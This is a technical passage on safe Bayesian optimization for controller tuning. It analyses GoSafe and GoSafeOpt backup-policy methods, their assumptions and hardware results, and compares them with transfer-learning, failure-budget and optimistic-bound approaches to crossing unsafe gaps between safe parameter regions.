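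In the running example, L_x = 1 works because any two trajectories of the same policy move closer together. A strongly damped arm may behave similarly. An engineer can look for signs of this by repeating a safe policy from slightly different starting states and watching whether the trajectories converge. The proof applies L_x only to backup policies, and only near their stored states, so a smaller local constant would be enough if the engineer knew where it was valid. Both papers, however, assume one constant for the whole state space.

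Fiedler and colleagues examined how realistic it is to assume known constants for the parameters, but not for starting states. They stress that a strict safety rule allows no tuning phase, because the constants must be right from the first trial. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from data doesn't solve this, because the trials that produce the data must already be safe. They still prefer a Lipschitz constant to a norm bound, because engineers can relate a limit on slope to what they know about a machine. They concede that the exact constant is rarely known and that a very cautious value hampers exploration, but consider this unavoidable for any assumption of this kind.

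Their results on 100 random functions show that too large a norm bound B can prevent exploration, while too small a bound can lead to safety violations. With the correct bound, 30% of SafeOpt's runs never started exploring, and with twice the correct bound, 68% didn't. With a quarter of the correct bound, only 3% failed to start, but the average rate of safety violations was 0.86%. L_x and Ξ involve a similar trade-off, since values that are too large stop global steps at the first check and values that are too small make them unsafe.

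Later work offers advice but no general method. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation and leave practitioners to judge the assumptions case by case. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls finding an upper bound "not trivial" and recommends a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) bases its guarantees for several constraints on Lipschitz constants and worst-case noise bounds because engineers can interpret them. This argument works well for Ξ, which is essentially a speed limit, but less well for L_x, because small differences can grow throughout a trial.

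In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data instead. They generate random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound from the upper end of those functions' norms. They must assume that the true norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. They note that the method also works for extensions of SafeOpt such as GoSafeOpt. The estimated bound can replace the known B and, through the kernel distance, L_a. GoSafeOpt would still need L_x and Ξ, which describe what happens during a trial.

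### Limits on states and limits on commands

The constraint must be the minimum of ḡ(x) along the trajectory, so it cannot limit accumulated cost. It also cannot limit the commands themselves, a restriction that neither paper discusses.

Suppose a gearbox can withstand a torque of 20 newton metres, and an untested high-gain policy commands 60 in a state that many safe rollouts have visited. The state closely matches one from those rollouts, so the boundary condition lets the trial continue. In the proof, the system counts as safe because some backup policy would be safe from this state. But the untested policy is still in control, and it commands more torque than the backup would have.

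This gap is easy to close because the computer can check each command before sending it and cap the torque at 20. If the same cap applies in every trial, it can be treated as part of the machine, and the rest of the proof is unaffected.

### Returning to the same starting state

The lower bound l(a) applies to a trial that starts in x0, and GoSafeOpt also uses it for every state on the rollout. Both uses require each trial to start in x0.

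In practice, a robot never returns to exactly the same state. If the starting state can be off by r, the safety margin can be smaller by L_x r. SafeOpt doesn't allow for this error, since it may certify a setting whose lower bound on the margin is exactly zero. For an arm that starts up to 5 millimetres from its intended position, with L_x = 2, the engineer should subtract 1 centimetre from every certified clearance.

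Sukhija and colleagues describe an extension for starting states that vary at random. The algorithm treats the starting state as a context, like the battery level in the earlier example, and chooses a setting for each one. The safe seed must then be safe from every possible starting state, which is a much stronger requirement. If the starting states vary continuously, the algorithm needs a grid over them, as GoSafe does.

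The proofs also don't cover returning the system to x0 after an interrupted trial. The arm stops wherever the backup policy has taken it, and someone or something has to move it back without hitting the obstacle. A person can often do this by hand with an arm, but not with a drone in flight. Prajapat and colleagues, whose system learns in one continuous run, instead explicitly assume controllability, meaning that some policy can steer the system, within a limited number of extra steps, from its present state to the one where the next exploration should begin.

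### A switch that works at once, every time

The proof assumes that when the check fails, the backup policy takes over in the same state the computer just measured. During any delay, the untested policy keeps running. In the trial of a = 0 with Ξ = 0.044, the check fails after 0.61 seconds. If the untested policy continues, the state reaches 0.5 at 0.69 seconds, so a delay of more than about 0.08 seconds makes the trial unsafe.

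An engineer can allow for a known delay by increasing Ξ by the farthest the system can move during the delay. At the example's top speed of 4.38, the more cautious value of 0.15 would cover a delay of 24 milliseconds. This works if the backup has full control once the delay is over. If every command takes time to reach the motor, the state also has to include the pending commands.

The switch can also fail completely, for instance if the software crashes or a cable comes loose. The failure probability δ doesn't include such failures. The gap in the running example contains about 100 settings, and GoSafeOpt has to interrupt a trial of each one. If the switch fails once in a thousand uses, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is almost 10%.

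It is safer for the computer to send a permission signal after each successful check, and for a separate circuit to start the backup as soon as a signal is missing. For a robot arm, the backup could be mechanical brakes, if braking is safe from every state the trial may reach. A balancing pendulum has no such simple backup, because it falls without active control.

### How long a backup has to last

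The proofs cover all future time, but even GoSafe's pseudocode stops each rollout at a time T. The rollout therefore provides only T - t1 seconds of evidence about a state it reaches at time t1.

A slowly unstable policy can pass a short trial and still exceed the limit when it is used again. In the cubic example with a gain of 10, the oscillation doubles about every 29 seconds. If it starts at 70% of the permitted amplitude, it reaches 89% after a ten-second trial, so the trial counts as safe and the computer stores the final state. If a new trial reaches that state after one second and switches to this policy for the remaining nine, the amplitude grows to 110% of the limit.

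A simple rule would prevent this, although neither paper includes it. A trial that switches at time s needs a backup that is safe for another T - s seconds. The stored rollout provides enough evidence if

$$T - t_1 \ \ge\ T - s, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad t_1 \le s.$$

The computer should therefore ignore any stored state that occurred later in its own rollout than the time elapsed so far in the new trial. In the running example, this rule has little effect, since the computer interrupts a = 0 after 0.59 seconds instead of 0.61. The rule is more restrictive when the goal is to find faster policies. If all known policies need two seconds to move the arm 30 centimetres, a policy that does it in one second will soon be ahead of every backup that the rule allows.

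Longer local trials avoid this problem. If local trials last twice as long as global ones, every state in their first half has enough evidence for a complete global trial. Storing only states from early in each rollout reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every trial lasts 2,000 steps, a state from step 400 has 1,600 steps of evidence, but a trial that switches at step 100 needs 1,900.

The remaining option is to show that the system has settled. An arm that has been at rest for several seconds will probably stay at rest, but a slow drift can look like rest in a short recording. The engineer can check for drift by letting a few of the most frequently used backups run for much longer than a normal trial. Wendl and colleagues point to some model-based methods that use predictive control to ensure the system can always return to a safe state, so safety doesn't depend on when a recording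 ended.

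## What the experiments show

Researchers have tested GoSafe and GoSafeOpt on three real machines: a Furuta pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. They report no unsafe trials on any of them. GoSafeOpt did have a handful of unsafe trials in simulation.

### A pendulum with two gains

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a controller for keeping the pendulum upright. They tuned two gains between 0 and 1, one for the pole's angle and one for the rotating arm's angle, and kept the others fixed. A trial was safe if both angles stayed below 90 degrees, and the reward depended mostly on how upright the pole was. The computer read the state only 50 times per second, while 1,000 is typical for robots. It switched to a backup policy when the lower bound on the margin fell below 1 radian. Since the margin can't exceed the remaining distance to 90 degrees, a correct bound forces the switch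 before either angle passes 33 degrees.

GoSafe ran 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials, then 100 trials from varying starting states, then global steps from the normal start. The computer interrupted most of the global steps, and the pole never fell. Eventually a global step finished in a second safe region, where further SafeOpt trials found a controller with a slightly better reward. When the researchers repeated the procedure, GoSafe again found better controllers than SafeOpt did.

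This is the best hardware evidence that switching to a backup policy works, because the machine is fast and unstable and the computer had to switch many times. The evidence that SafeOpt could never have reached the second region is weaker. For the gains, the Gaussian process had a variance of 5 and a lengthscale of 0.01, a hundredth of their range. By the earlier formula for a single measurement, scaled to this variance and with √β = √3, even a perfect measurement of the largest possible margin certifies gains only about 0.0026 away. Twenty such steps in a straight line cover about a twentieth of the range. (Both figures roughly double if the kernel multiplies this variance by the 0.2 that the paper gives for the starting states.) SafeOpt may therefore have run out of trials while it still had safe gains to try, and GoSafe had more than 100 extra trials. The interrupted trials between the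 two regions don't prove that SafeOpt had no safe path, since an interrupted setting may be safe and a path might go around an unsafe one.

Baumann and colleagues also ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a method that avoids settings it predicts are risky but allows failures. It found an optimum similar to GoSafe's after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed more than 120 trials, which is at least nine extra trials for each failure avoided compared with the first run and 14 compared with the second. Part of this difference arises because the researchers gave EIC a lengthscale ten times as long so that it would explore faster.

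### The simulated arm

Sukhija and colleagues gave GoSafeOpt two tasks on a simulated arm with seven joints, with 20 runs of 200 trials for each. In the reaching task, the hand had to get to a target quickly without first moving much farther away from it. A standard formula, the linear-quadratic regulator, computed the gains from two weights, one on tracking errors and one on the size of the commands:

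$$\text{error weight} = 10^{q}, \qquad \text{command weight} = 10^{r-2}.$$

The search tuned q and r. A grid search, which is possible only in simulation, showed a second safe region separate from the first at a precision of 0.1.

Under the formula, multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change the gains, so the controller depends only on the difference q - r. The task therefore has one effective parameter, which makes the search easier than its two nominal parameters suggest. But a search over one parameter can't go around an unsafe stretch, so this result is the clearest case in these experiments of a search crossing a real gap.

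SafeOpt stayed in the first region and barely improved on its initial policy, while GoSafeOpt crossed the gap and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. The starting point made this contrast as large as possible, because the safe seed already contained a nearly optimal policy for the first region.

On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. About four of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 trials were unsafe. All of them were local steps, so the confidence bounds that had certified these settings were at fault, not the backup policies. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have made similar mistakes if it had started in the other region. They suggest a larger β for anyone who wants to avoid all unsafe trials, though this slows the search.

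In the path-following task, the hand had to move along a curve as fast as possible without straying too far from it. The search tuned four parameters, including the speed along the curve. GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers than SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt that handles more parameters by replacing the fixed grid with a moving swarm of candidate settings. Both methods were safe in every trial. EIC found controllers about as good as GoSafeOpt's but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run. Sukhija and colleagues don't report a grid search for this task, so it is unclear whether GoSafeOpt crossed a gap between safe regions or just searched a connected one faster.

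### A real arm beside a wall

The real arm had to follow a path close to a wall. Sukhija and colleagues tuned three multipliers between 0 and 1.2, one for the stiffness in each direction. A value of 1 reproduces the manufacturer's controller, and the search started at 0.6 for all three. GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm each had three runs of 50 trials, and no trial was unsafe. In one documented global step, the untested policy drove the arm towards the wall until the computer switched to a backup, which pulled the arm away. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

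GoSafeOpt found a clearly better controller than SafeOptSwarm. In the two directions that mattered for the path, it chose 1.2, which is stiffer than the manufacturer's setting and tracked the path more accurately. But Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the safe settings formed separate regions, and they believed the settings were connected. If so, SafeOptSwarm should have found the same controller with enough trials, and the experiment tests whether jumping saves trials.

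A rough calculation suggests that local steps would take more than half of the 50 trials to go from 0.6 to 1.2 in two directions at once, a distance of 0.85. The lengthscale was 0.1 and the factor √β was 3. With a prior variance of 1 and a measured margin of 1, a single perfect measurement certifies settings up to 0.032 away, so covering the distance takes about 26 steps. A global step can cover it in one trial.

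However, this task suited GoSafeOpt because the best stiffness was at the edge of the search range. GoSafeOpt tends to select uncertain settings, which early on tend to lie at the edges. If the best stiffness had been at 0.9, a jump to the edge would have helped less, and local steps would have had less distance to cover. We can't tell from three runs on a single task how often jumping helps.

### An easy gap in the step-count study

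The earlier study of how many local and global steps to take has the same feature. It used a simulated system with one parameter a between -6 and 5:

$$s_{k+1} = 1.01\sqrt{|s_k|} - 0.2\sqrt{|a\,y_k|} + v_k,$$

where y is a noisy reading of the state s and v is a small disturbance. A trial starts at 0 and is safe if |s| stays below 0.9. (The paper prints this constraint with the sign reversed, which would make the starting state unsafe.) Without noise, the state settles at (1.01 - 0.2√|a|)². Only settings with |a| below 0.094 are then unsafe, so the gap takes up less than 2% of the range. The best setting is a = -6, again at the edge.

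The backups also suit this experiment unusually well, and a search with accurate lower bounds is almost certain to find one. Without noise, a and -a produce the same behavior, so every policy on the left has an equivalent on the right, except for those below -5. Even at a = -6, the state rises only to 0.27, and a safe trial of a = 5 passes through the same states on its way to 0.32.

Other systems probably also need enough local steps before each global phase. The best number may differ from the five per round found in this study, because a wider gap between safe regions or less familiar states on the far side would change the balance between local and global steps.

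### A walking robot

Widmer and colleagues applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. An existing controller planned the steps, and GoSafeOpt tuned the gains used to correct the joints when they deviated from the plan. The researchers extended GoSafeOpt to treat the gait as a context, so that it could use data from one gait when tuning another. They tuned a trot first and then a crawl.

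The simulations disturbed the motors enough to make some controllers unstable, and each method ran ten times. GoSafeOpt and SafeOpt had no unsafe trials. The ordinary search of Srinivas and colleagues, which ignores safety, was unsafe in 4.7% of cases for the trot and 8% for the crawl. GoSafeOpt performed almost as well as this unrestricted search and found better gains faster than SafeOpt. For the crawl, the versions that could use data from the trot did better than those that started afresh. Most settings the unrestricted search tried were safe, so avoiding unsafe trials on this task is less impressive than it would be on the pendulum.

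On the real robot, three runs of 50 trials (possibly 50 for each gait) had no unsafe trials, and the tuned gains greatly reduced the tracking errors. The best gains for the trot did poorly on the crawl, which justified tuning each gait separately. But Widmer and colleagues ran no other search method on the real robot, so we can't tell from these runs what the global steps contributed. The only demonstration that the method finds separate safe regions is one example run of 150 trials on a simulated pendulum.

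The safety constraint here was also narrow. It limited how far the joint angles could deviate from the plan but did not directly forbid falls. The state included the 12 joint angles and their speeds but not the tilt of the body. A robot that is tipping over can have the same joint angles as one that is walking steadily, so the robot's current state could match a stored one even though the stored state's backup policy no longer works.

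The check during global steps was also looser on the real robot than in simulation. The computer measured the distance to the nearest stored state and continued the trial if a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 gave a high enough probability of exceeding that distance. For backups with a large margin, the chosen thresholds allow a distance of about 2.6 in simulation and 3.9 on the robot. The paper does not mention rescaling the state, so if the angles were in radians, a single joint on the robot could be more than half a turn from its stored position without triggering a backup. Widmer and colleagues warn that choosing these values poorly can make global steps unsafe or prevent them altogether.

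### No independent rerun

As of December 2026, nobody outside the original group of researchers appears to have published a rerun of GoSafe or GoSafeOpt. Sukhija and Krause, who co-wrote the GoSafeOpt paper, also worked on the quadruped study. *Towards Safe Global Optimality in Robot Learning with GoSafe*, by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, reported earlier experiments on a real robot arm, but it is by the same team.

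Recent hardware studies have mostly improved the local search. In 2026, Tokmak and colleagues tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 trials, starting from one known safe setting, and the pole swayed much less afterwards. In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues, including Baumann from the GoSafe team, safely tuned a controller for the same make of arm as in the GoSafeOpt experiments. In a synthetic test with occasional very large measurement errors, they found that classic safe Bayesian optimization tried unsafe settings. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also assume that such errors are extremely rare, so they could do the same.

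Other methods also use backup policies. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues ran on a real race car, is the most similar to global safe Bayesian optimization because it also tries new policies with a backup ready. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system learns from people which situations look unsafe. When it raises an alarm, a backup controller steers the robot towards a stored safe trajectory. This method makes an existing policy safer but doesn't search for better parameters.

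### The tested algorithm is not the proved one

The algorithms run on these machines differ from the ones the safety theorems cover. The largest difference is probably in β, which sets the width of the confidence bounds. The theorems use a formula that increases β as the search goes on, whereas every experiment used a fixed value.

For the real arm, it is possible to estimate how much this matters. The noise in g had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the search distinguished backups with margins above 1.1, so the norm bound B must be at least about 1.1. With δ = 0.01, the formula requires a √β of at least

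$$1.1 + 4 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{0 + 1 + 4.6} \approx 3.9$$

before the first measurement, and the experiment used 3. The information term γ then grows quickly, because with a lengthscale of 0.1 there is room for 50 settings that reveal almost nothing about one another. By the fiftieth trial, γ is about 61 and √β about 11. A single measurement at a new setting would then leave an error bar of about 3 on either side, which is useless for certifying a margin of 1. The formula is sufficient but not necessary, so a factor of 3 may well be safe. The theorem just doesn't say so.

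The quadruped study reports β = 16. This means 16 standard deviations in the notation of the study's theorem, but only 4 if the software takes the square root, as in the formula for GoSafeOpt. The second reading is more plausible because the simulated reaching task also uses a factor of 4. Anyone repeating the experiment has to check the code.

A second difference is that the simplified boundary condition used distances from a simulator and preparatory trials on the robot, not from known values of L_x and Ξ. Those preparatory trials also needed valid constants, and they aren't counted in the 50 trials per run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that most hardware applications of safe Bayesian optimization also fix β and the kernel's settings. It calls for work outside the laboratory that shows how engineers can determine these values before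 the search.

### How much a clean record proves

The theorems don't cover the tested versions, so the only evidence that these versions are safe is their record in the experiments. Suppose each trial independently has the same probability p of being unsafe. The probability of n safe trials in a row is then (1 - p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Observing n safe trials and no unsafe ones therefore rules out values of p above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but doesn't rule out lower values.

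The guarantee itself concerns whole runs, because δ limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe trial at all. The same calculation works for runs:

| Experiment | Runs and trials | Unsafe trials | Upper limit per trial | Upper limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pendulum | at least 2 runs of over 120 | 0 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Simulated arm, reaching | 20 runs of 200 | about 4 | 0.23% | not reported |
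| Simulated arm, path following | 20 runs of 200 | 0 | 0.07% | 14% |
| Real arm | 3 runs of 50 | 0 | 2.0% | 63% |
| Real quadruped | 3 runs of 50 | 0 | 2.0% | 63% |

The limits per trial are optimistic because trials in the same run share a model and constants, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The limits also combine local and global steps. The real arm ran at most five global steps after each local phase of up to 20 steps, so its three runs probably contained around 30 global steps. The limit for global steps alone is close to 10%.

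Confirming a δ of 0.01 by experiment would take 299 runs without a safety violation, or almost 15,000 trials at 50 trials per run. No laboratory is likely to do this on a real arm, so the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal.

If the real arm had the same failure rate as the simulated reaching task, 0.1% per trial, the probability that all 150 trials would be safe is 86%. At ten times that rate, 1% per trial, the probability would still be 22%, but an engineer who tuned an arm for 50 trials would have a 39% chance of at least one unsafe trial.

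## Crossing the gap without a backup policy

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt can cross an unsafe gap because a computer can stop a bad trial before it does damage. Some trials can't be stopped in time. A patient may already have swallowed the drug, an electrical pulse to a nerve ends before anyone can react, and a chemical batch may be ruined before any instrument detects a problem. To cross the gap in such systems, a method has to drop one of the other three premises of the impossibility argument: that only g's regularity is known, that all data come from the seed and the expansion from it, or that every trial must be safe.

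Extra knowledge about g is the most efficient way to cross the gap because it requires no trials. An engineer who knows of a symmetry like the one between a and -a in the running example can build it into the Gaussian process by computing the kernel from |a| and |a'|. Engineers rarely know such an exact rule, but they often have data from a similar system.

### Data from a related task

Li and colleagues call the system with plenty of old data the source task and the new system the target task. They fit a single Gaussian process to both. Their preferred version treats the target's constraint as the source's constraint plus a difference:

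$$g(a) = g_s(a) + r(a).$$

Each term on the right has its own prior. Suppose the source data determine g_s almost exactly at a setting a', but there are no target data anywhere near it. The best guess for g(a') is then g_s(a'), and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference r. If σ_r is the standard deviation of r, the lower bound is

$$l(a') = g_s(a') - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_r.$$

The locality theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to settings far from all the data, and here the source data lie next to a'. In the running example, suppose a simulator gives a margin of 0.352 at a = -1.2. With the factor 2, the search can certify this setting if σ_r is at most 0.176, and then run the trial without monitoring it.

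The clearest test used the Branin function, a standard two-parameter test function, with two separate safe regions in the target task. Li and colleagues created five versions of the source task by randomly changing the function's constants, and ran each method five times per version. Each run used 100 source measurements, 20 initial safe target measurements and 100 further trials. The joint model reached both regions in all 25 runs, while an ordinary search without source data never left the first. About 0.1% of the joint model's trials were unsafe, compared with none of the ordinary search's.

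The test problems favoured the joint model, because Li and colleagues kept only those in which each of the target's safe regions overlapped with a safe area of the source. This was reasonable, since the source data can't help locate a region that is unsafe in the source. But the result doesn't show how often real pairs of tasks overlap like this.

On random functions of two parameters, the joint models reached between 2.7 and 3.0 regions on average. The ordinary search reached 1.29, so it sometimes crossed a gap too. About 4% of its trials on these functions were unsafe, and faulty certification may explain some of its crossings.

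Li and colleagues also used recorded data from two related engines, with limits on temperature. They couldn't count the safe regions in this data, but the joint model covered the safe area with far fewer trials than the ordinary search. About 6% of the joint model's trials broke the limits, compared with 5% for the ordinary search. Both figures are well above the 2.3% that the factor 2 allows when the model fits well. The search only picked from existing recordings, so no engine was at risk.

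All these experiments tested active learning, where the goal is to learn a function across the whole safe region rather than find its maximum. The certification step is the same in optimization, so the results should apply there too.

### When the tasks differ more than the model allows

The joint model estimates σ_r from places where it has data from both tasks. Before the first jump, these all lie on the near side of the gap, so predictions for the far side depend on the difference between the tasks being about as large there.

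Suppose σ_r is 0.1 in the running example because the simulator matches the real system well for positive a. The lower bound at a = -1.2 is then 0.352 - 0.2 = 0.152, so the search certifies the setting. If the real system has a fault that reduces the margin by 0.5 for negative a, the true margin is -0.148 and the trial is unsafe. None of the earlier trials could have revealed the fault. Fiedler and colleagues saw a similar failure with a single task when they gave SafeOpt a norm bound that was too small.

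If the two tasks have nothing in common, the outcome depends on the kernel. Li and colleagues explain that with a kernel that can treat the tasks as independent, the search may perform like an ordinary one. With any other kernel, the model may fit the target badly. The sum of g_s and r carries this risk because it always includes the source in its model of the target. A more flexible kernel can learn that the tasks are unrelated, but it has more settings to fit. On the engine data, it was overconfident about safety at first, and 9% of its trials broke the limits.

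Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, try to account for errors in the estimated similarity. Instead of a single estimate, they use a whole range of plausible correlations between the tasks and widen the confidence bounds until they hold for all of them. The new width factor is

$$\sqrt{\bar\beta} = \lambda\,\frac{2\,\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma} + \gamma \max \sqrt{\beta},$$

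where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all measurements, σ is the noise level, and λ and γ grow with the range of correlations. This is a real guarantee, but an expensive one. With 100 measurements of typical size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the first term alone is at least 200, so the bounds would be at least 200 standard deviations wide on either side.

In their simulation, Lübsen and colleagues therefore set λ to zero, which removes the first term and with it the theorem's guarantee. They argue that the full bound protects all tasks at once, but only the real system has to be safe. They tuned the controllers of a simulated laser system using two inaccurate models of it. The search found the best setting at every level of inaccuracy they tried, though it took longer with worse models. The test didn't involve separate safe regions.

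An engineer also has to decide which old data to borrow. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* deals with mobile network antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. To tune a new antenna's tilt, the algorithm finds the existing antenna that responded most similarly to changes in beam width, then adds ten tilt data points from that antenna to the model. In an example run that tuned beam width, borrowed data created three separate safe regions. The method assumes that antennas that respond similarly to one parameter also respond similarly to the other. This held in the simulations, but the algorithm doesn't check it on the new antenna before the first trial.

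Sometimes failures in the source task do no harm. Li and colleagues point out that simulator data need not satisfy the constraint. For a chemical plant, the source task could be a small laboratory batch, which a chemist can spoil without doing harm to learn where the gap begins and ends.

### Spending a budget of failures

If failures do little harm, the search can try to cross the gap by testing settings at random. In the running example, suppose the search has certified everything from 0.5 upwards and tries random settings below 0.5. About 41% of them are safe, so it would fail 1.4 times on average before landing in the left-hand region. If up to three failures were allowed, it would succeed 88% of the time. But if only 1% of the untested settings were safe, it would fail 99 times on average.

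*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for deciding when to take such risks. The paper's example is a drilling machine, where trying a few bad settings may break a drill bit but help find a way to drill faster.

The method sets a required probability of safety, which changes after every trial. While the requirement is 50% or less, the search may jump anywhere, though it favors settings that are promising and likely to be safe. Above 50%, it is limited to settings that meet the requirement. Each failure raises the requirement, and more steeply when few allowed failures are left. For example, a requirement of 10% rises to about 18% if the first of 100 trials fails and leaves nine allowed failures, but to almost 99% if a failure leaves only one. The requirement slowly falls during a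 run without failures, so that the search doesn't end with allowed failures unused.

In a test with six parameters, 100 trials and ten permitted failures, the method ended closer to the optimum on average than two competing methods, which tended to run out of failures early. But the unsafe areas here were separate from each other, with a safe path around each one. The test therefore shows that the method uses its limited trials and failures well, but not that it can find disconnected safe regions.

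The method can also exceed its budget, because once the budget is used up, it continues with settings estimated to be 99% safe. If 50 trials remained and each were exactly 99% safe, the chance of at least one more failure would be about 40%. An engineer who can't accept another failure would need to stop the search when the budget runs out.

### Optimistic bounds

HdSafeBO, which Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, introduced, has no fixed budget. It requires only that each trial be safe with at least a chosen probability α. The search may try a setting if

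$$\mu(a) + \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge 0, \qquad \text{where } \Phi(\beta) \le 1-\alpha.$$

Here β multiplies the standard deviation directly. If α is above one half, β is negative and the rule uses a lower bound, as SafeOpt does. If α is below one half, β can be positive, and the rule uses an upper bound. The search may then try any setting except those the data have all but ruled out. The upper bound is positive far from all data, so the search can try the far side of a gap from the start.

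The tradeoff is a very weak safety guarantee. With β = 2, the value Wei and colleagues used in all their main experiments, each trial is only guaranteed to be safe with a probability of at least 2.3%.

In practice, 81% of HdSafeBO's trials on random functions with 1,000 parameters were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for its rivals. But the safety threshold was so low that, if the functions had the usual variance of 1, a setting picked at random would be safe about 77% of the time, so the rivals did no better than chance and HdSafeBO did only slightly better. HdSafeBO did find much better settings, while SafeOpt couldn't expand from its starting points.

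HdSafeBO also limits each trial to a box around the best safe setting so far. The box grows after a series of improvements and shrinks after a series of unsafe or disappointing trials. On a simulated hand with 55 muscles, removing the box made the search less safe, whereas values of β from 0 to 16 gave similar results. The box may therefore have contributed more to safety than the bound. However, the search can jump to another safe region only if part of that region lies inside the box.

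Wei and colleagues then used HdSafeBO on a paralysed patient with electrodes implanted at the spinal cord. Each stimulus lasted 0.8 seconds, which makes this a one-shot system. They tried to activate one leg muscle without activating the others. After 132 initial trials with typical therapy settings, the algorithm recommended 441 more over a month, and control improved for seven of eight muscles. Three of the recommended settings were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no injury or pain.

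The 0.7% rate is far better than the guarantee, probably because the researchers restricted the search to settings that fit clinical experience. They warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. They didn't count safe regions in any of these experiments, so it is unclear whether the search ever crossed a gap.

### One safe seed per region

SafeOpt can expand from several safe regions at once, without modification, if its seed contains a setting from each. The expert then has to know that each region exists and name a setting in it that is certain to be safe. The search will never find a separate region that the expert hasn't thought of. The risk of including an unsafe setting also grows with the number of settings. If an expert supplies five and each independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 23%.

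Experts often take such a setting from another system, for example a dose that other patients tolerated or a recipe used at another plant. They are also borrowing data from a related task, but they assume the difference r is harmless. With the joint model, the engineer at least has to state how large the difference might be.

### Choosing an approach

| Approach | What it must know or tolerate | What it can find | Suitable systems |
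|---|---|---|---|
| Related data (Li and colleagues) | How much the two tasks can differ, including beyond the gap | Regions that are safe in both tasks | New versions of a known product; systems with a good simulator |
| Failure budget (Marco and colleagues) | A limited number of failures, and possibly a few more | Any region, if the budget lasts | Systems where failures are cheap, such as a drill that breaks a bit |
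| Optimistic bounds (Wei and colleagues) | Unsafe trials, with almost no guaranteed limit on how many | Regions that extend into the current search box | Systems with many parameters, mostly safe settings and mild failures |
| Several safe seeds | One safe setting in each region | Only regions the expert already knows | Systems with a long record of use |
| GoSafeOpt | The full state, valid L_x and Ξ, and a switch that works in time | Regions where some policy stays close to known safe rollouts | Machines that a computer can watch and take over during a trial |
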